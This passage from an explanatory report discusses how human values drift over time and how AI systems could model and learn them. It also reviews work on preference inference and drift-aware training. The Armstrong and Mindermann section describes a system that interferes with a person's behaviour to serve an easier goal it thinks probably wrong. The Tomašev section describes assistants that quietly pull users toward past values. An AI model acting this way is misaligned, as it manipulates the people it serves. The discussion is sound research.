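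Testing the feedback loop requires a different comparison, because retraining a shared model affects all its users at once. Researchers would need many separate communities, each with its own copy of a model. They would regularly retrain half of the copies on their own community's conversations and ratings, and the other half on data collected before the trial. If the loop narrows values, people's priorities should become more alike in the communities whose conversations and ratings are used for retraining than in the others. Each community would count as roughly one observation, however many people lived in it.

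## What each finding would require of a model of human values

The panel study that could best measure how values change over a lifetime would not finish until 2078, but engineers are building AI systems now. They can prepare by writing one model with a separate term for each kind of change, and later studies would show which terms matter.

### One model for every kind of change

The model follows one value in one person, such as how much Marta values security. It has two equations:

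v(t + 1) = v(t) + k × [b − v(t)] + d + g × x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = v(t) + e(t)

The first describes how her value changes from year to year, and the second describes her answer when someone asks about it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v(t) | her value in year t, which nobody can observe directly |
| b | her baseline, which differs between people and, on average, between birth cohorts |
| k | the share of the distance to the baseline that the value closes in a year, from 0 to 1 |
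| d | a steady yearly change |
| x(t) and g | her exposure to AI in year t, and how far one unit of exposure moves the value |
| w(t) | a random change that becomes part of the value |
| y(t) | her answer in year t |
| e(t) | noise that affects only that answer |

If Marta's value is one point above her baseline and k is 0.1, the baseline term lowers it by 0.1 points in the first year. Each view of value change is a particular setting of these terms.

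| View | Setting |
|---|---|
| Adults have settled dispositions | k is close to 1, and d and g are zero |
| Generations replace one another | the same, but the average b differs between cohorts |
| People update and keep each change | k and d are zero, and w is large |
| People change steadily through life | k is zero, and each person has their own d |
| Values follow roles | b shifts when someone takes on a role and stays there while the role lasts |
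| People make up answers when asked | e is large, and its average depends on the wording |
| AI changes values | g is not zero |

The terms also interact. If k is above zero, an AI system's influence fades after the exposure ends, as most of the effect did in the persuasion trials. If k is zero, every influence is permanent. A few answers from one person aren't enough to determine all of these numbers, so engineers would have to estimate most of them from panels of many people.

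### How long an answer stays useful

An illustrative example shows what the numbers imply. Suppose that answers have a variance of 1 across people and that the noise in each answer has a variance of 0.34, which is within the range that panel studies of attitudes have found. Random drift adds 0.01 a year, and for now there is no baseline. If a system uses an answer that is t years old as its estimate of the person's present value, the expected squared error is

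0.34 + 0.01 × t.

Drift takes 34 years to contribute as much error as the noise in a single answer. If the person gives ten answers in the same week and their errors are independent, averaging reduces the noise to 0.034, and drift matches it after 3.4 years. So the better the original measurement, the sooner drift becomes the main source of error. The ten old answers are still worth keeping, because their average remains more accurate than a single new answer for about 30 years.

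A baseline limits how stale an answer can get. If k is 0.1 and the person has been moving around their baseline for a long time, the expected squared distance between their value then and now can never exceed

2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.105.

The error from drift then never grows as large as the noise in a single answer. It equals the noise in the average of ten answers after 3.7 years, but soon stops growing. If k is 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.027, which is smaller than the noise even in the average of ten answers.

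The best time to ask again therefore depends on k. Without a baseline, one new question after 3.4 years would add little, because the answer is so noisy that it should get only a sixth of the weight. The system should ask either another batch of questions or one every year. With one question a year, the best weight for each new answer settles at about 16 percent, and an answer loses half its influence in about four years. With a baseline, ten answers spread over ten years give a better estimate of it than ten in one week, because the person may have had an unusual week or year.

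*LATTE* (2026), a method for forecasting what a user will want from a language model, includes a similar result. An average of past states can beat the latest one when drift is small relative to noise, but it falls behind when drift continues in one direction.

A model that serves a whole population goes out of date through changes that people share, because random changes in individuals mostly cancel out across thousands of people. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error of an average is about 0.01 standard deviations. If everyone moved in the same direction at the average pace Lersch found, the change would exceed that error in about 17 months. But a shift of 0.01 would hardly matter. If the engineers could tolerate an error of 0.1, they could wait 14 years before retraining the model.

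They will almost certainly replace the model before then for other reasons. A sudden shift is more of a concern, so it would make sense to keep surveying the same group of people and retrain when their average moves too far. With 2,000 people, the measured change would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a shift of 0.1 would be easy to see.

### Which designs each finding would rule out

Several of the findings below could be true at once, for different values or different people.

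| If research found | An AI system should | This would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are mostly noise | average many answers and vary the wording | following whatever the user said last |
| Values settle early | keep adults' old answers and sample each new generation | a population model that never hears from people who came of age after its launch |
| Values change throughout life | give old answers less weight and ask again at every age | a permanent profile from one round of questions |
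| Societies move in a predictable direction | include a tested forecast in its population model | a fixed population average |
| The result depends on the path | keep track of several possible futures | a single prediction of what someone would want on reflection |
| Reflection leads people to agree | estimate the shared end point and check it with real deliberation | treating today's disagreements as permanent |
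| AI strongly influences values | record exposure and compare users with people who had less of it | treating users' later answers as independent evidence |

The row on social direction is easy to misuse. A good forecast that a country will become less religious would help engineers decide when to collect new data, but it would not justify giving believers today the answers their grandchildren might prefer.

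Strong AI influence would be the hardest finding to design around. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work at Google DeepMind with a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Because the picture is an average over the past, the pull is always towards who the user used to be. Meanwhile, the world changes in ways that reward new values, and the user tries to adapt. If the best values move at a constant speed s, the user ends up behind them by

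s × (a + u) / (u × m),

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how fast it updates its picture and m is how fast the user adapts.

With the paper's default settings (s = 0.002, u = 0.1, m = 0.05), a user without any pull trails by 0.04. A pull of 0.1 raises this to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. But the distance between the user and the assistant's picture of the user is s/u, or 0.02, whatever the pull. Engineers who checked only this distance could not tell whether the assistant was holding the user back. Faster updating greatly reduces the effect of the pull. With u at 1, a pull of 0.1 leaves the user trailing by 0.044 instead of 0.08.

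Tomašev and colleagues tested none of this on people, and some of their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. They prove that the best constant pull is as close to zero as possible, but in their model the assistant never has more information than the user about how the world has changed. They also assume that each environment has a best set of values, though they say this is not an ethical claim. What they call lock-in is mostly delay. In their equations for a single user, the gap left by a sudden change in the world halves in about 14 steps without an assistant. With an assistant whose picture of the user is accurate when the change happens, halving the gap takes about 25 steps at a pull of 0.1 and 80 at a pull of 0.5. Users eventually catch up, but if a step were a month, a user with a pull of 0.5 would need nearly seven years to get halfway.

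### What behaviour cannot reveal

Averaging removes errors only if they go in both directions. Suppose a man always eats more than he wants to because his office is full of biscuits. His error has the same sign every day, so we could add a constant error, c, to the second equation:

y(t) = v(t) + c + e(t).

If we raise v by one point and lower c by one point, every predicted answer stays the same. As with age, period and cohort, no amount of data of the same kind can separate the two.

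In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly the observed behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and choose well, hate it and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and just act this way.

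Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a cake-hater who eats cake by mistake every day, though nobody would believe in one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One of the shortest descriptions is that the person wants exactly what they do, which counts every mistake as something they wanted. A realistic account has to be longer because it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. It would have to include, for example, that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the opposite account of the person at almost no extra length.

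Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about short descriptions for any reasonable programming language. They argue well that the realistic account is much longer, but this is only a conjecture. People often agree about what someone else wants, which shows that the task is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a mistake, and that an AI system would need such assumptions too. It couldn't learn them from behaviour alone.

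Change over time makes the problem harder because a person's wants and mistakes can both shift. Suppose a careful saver starts gambling at 50. He may have come to value excitement more. He may have kept the same values but become addicted. Or he may have wanted excitement all along and overcome an excessive fear of losing money. All three explanations fit his bank statements, but a good assistant would respond to each differently. The gambling could last for years in each case, so a panel study could show a lasting change in his behavior without showing whether his values had changed.

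An AI system that is unsure about this may also have a reason to interfere. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves some other, easier goal. Suppose that leaving the person alone earns 10 points by their real goal. After interference, the real goal earns 5 and the easier goal earns 100. If the system gives the easier goal a 10 percent chance of being what the person really wants, interference scores

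0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5.

The system therefore interferes, though it thinks it is probably wrong about the goal.

Data other than choices would help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls either way, so only her reasoning shows what she wants. Keswani and colleagues found that their models made the most errors about the people whose choices about kidneys were least stable. They similarly conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed. A system could ask the gambler for his reasons, although people don't always know them.

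It could also ask him again once he knows the outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Researchers could compare what he chooses when rested and when tired, or with and without accurate odds. It would be best if he had described in advance what he would regard as a mistake. Each of these methods relies on an assumption, such as that people choose better when rested, but the assumption is easy to state and the gambler can object to it.

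### Learning methods that allow for drift

Researchers have already built change into the training of language models. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies the influence of each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1),

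where T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its influence in about 14 time steps. At 1, old and new comparisons would count equally, as they do in the standard method.

In one test, the training data moved gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for the standard methods. The gap reached as much as 20 points when most preferences flipped suddenly near the end of the data. Without drift, the new and standard methods did equally well. Adding the date to each request but otherwise training as usual hardly helped.

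These results are encouraging, but the drift was simulated. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the date the preferences changed, which engineers would not normally know. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker under drift. With a fixed target, standard methods can halve the limit on their error with four times as much data, but halving the limit proved for this method takes sixteen times as much. The model also stays fixed after training, while its users keep changing.

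*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a much longer timescale. The team trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, two models per century, to stand in for the people of the time. The three tasks for AI systems were to follow these changing values, to predict the next ones, and to interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress. The team compared retraining on each century's preferences with extrapolating past changes into the future.

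Neither approach won consistently. On the prediction task, the best extrapolating system scored 29.5 and the best retrained one 23.3 when both used reinforcement learning from human feedback. With direct preference optimisation, retraining was slightly ahead, at 31.7 against 31.3. The team calls the results exploratory and reports that its historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited degree. This is unsurprising because the models started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. The scoring is a bigger problem because a system earns a higher score for progress by being closer to the values of later centuries, so whatever people came to believe counts as an improvement. Qiu later led the 2025 work on lock-in, which used real conversations with chatbots instead of old books to look for narrowing.

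Most work since then has tried to adapt a system to individual users. *SPRInG* (2026) assumes that their preferences drift gradually and that the record of their conversations is noisy. *FleetPilot* (2026) allows for preferences that change within days or even hours, in which case a system that waits for the next retraining may serve outdated ones. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an assistant a written memory of the user, which the assistant can correct. The paper separates errors caused by the assistant's inability to see the user's preferences from errors caused by changes in those preferences, much as the two equations above separate e from w.

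The more interesting methods try not to treat every surprise as a change in what the user wants. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several descriptions of what a user might want, gives more weight to those that fit the user's feedback, and ignores greetings and typing errors. *PEARL* (2026) uses the fact that some preferences go out of date faster than others. When its predictions about one kind of preference are unexpectedly bad, it lowers its confidence about that kind only. The large differences between survey items support this approach. But the method reacts to prediction errors, which could also come from the user having a bad week or from the system's own influence.

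*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) still makes the older assumption that each user has one hidden set of preferences that never changes, and it treats inconsistent choices as noise. That may be good enough for a short tutoring course.

These methods mostly learn preferences, such as how long an explanation should be or which drink a user likes, rather than values in Schwartz's sense. Engineers could combine a part that adapts quickly to such preferences with one that updates its estimate of the user's values over years. If both parts updated at the same speed, the system would either be too slow to shorten its answers or too quick to infer that a user no longer cares about her family.

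### Why the rate of change cannot decide whose values count

Knowing how fast a person's values change doesn't settle whether an AI assistant should help them act on their current values. Suppose researchers knew every number in the model for one man. His attachment to tradition is falling by 0.02 a year, none of the fall is noise and no AI system caused it. At 40, he asks an assistant to help him sign a binding agreement to run the family farm as his grandparents did. The assistant can predict that he probably won't care about this at 70, when the agreement will still bind him.

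Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. A rate of change is also only a description, and the average speed of a change doesn't show whether it is for the better. A fast change may be an insight, such as a student's horror when she learns how factory farms work, and a slow one may be a loss of sympathy for strangers.

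This is easy to overlook because engineers can use a number such as γ for two purposes. When they estimate what someone values now, older answers should count for less if values drift, and data can show how much less. But if they use the same discount to decide how much the person's earlier wishes deserve to count, they are making a moral judgement. The man's promise to his grandparents may be twenty years old and poor evidence of what he wants today, yet he may still owe it some respect.

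Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes giving weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves, but someone must still choose the weights. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping language models up to date, similarly describes continual alignment as deciding which values a system should preserve, update or apply only in some contexts. Developers who set such weights should publish them so that the people whose values the system learns can dispute the choice.
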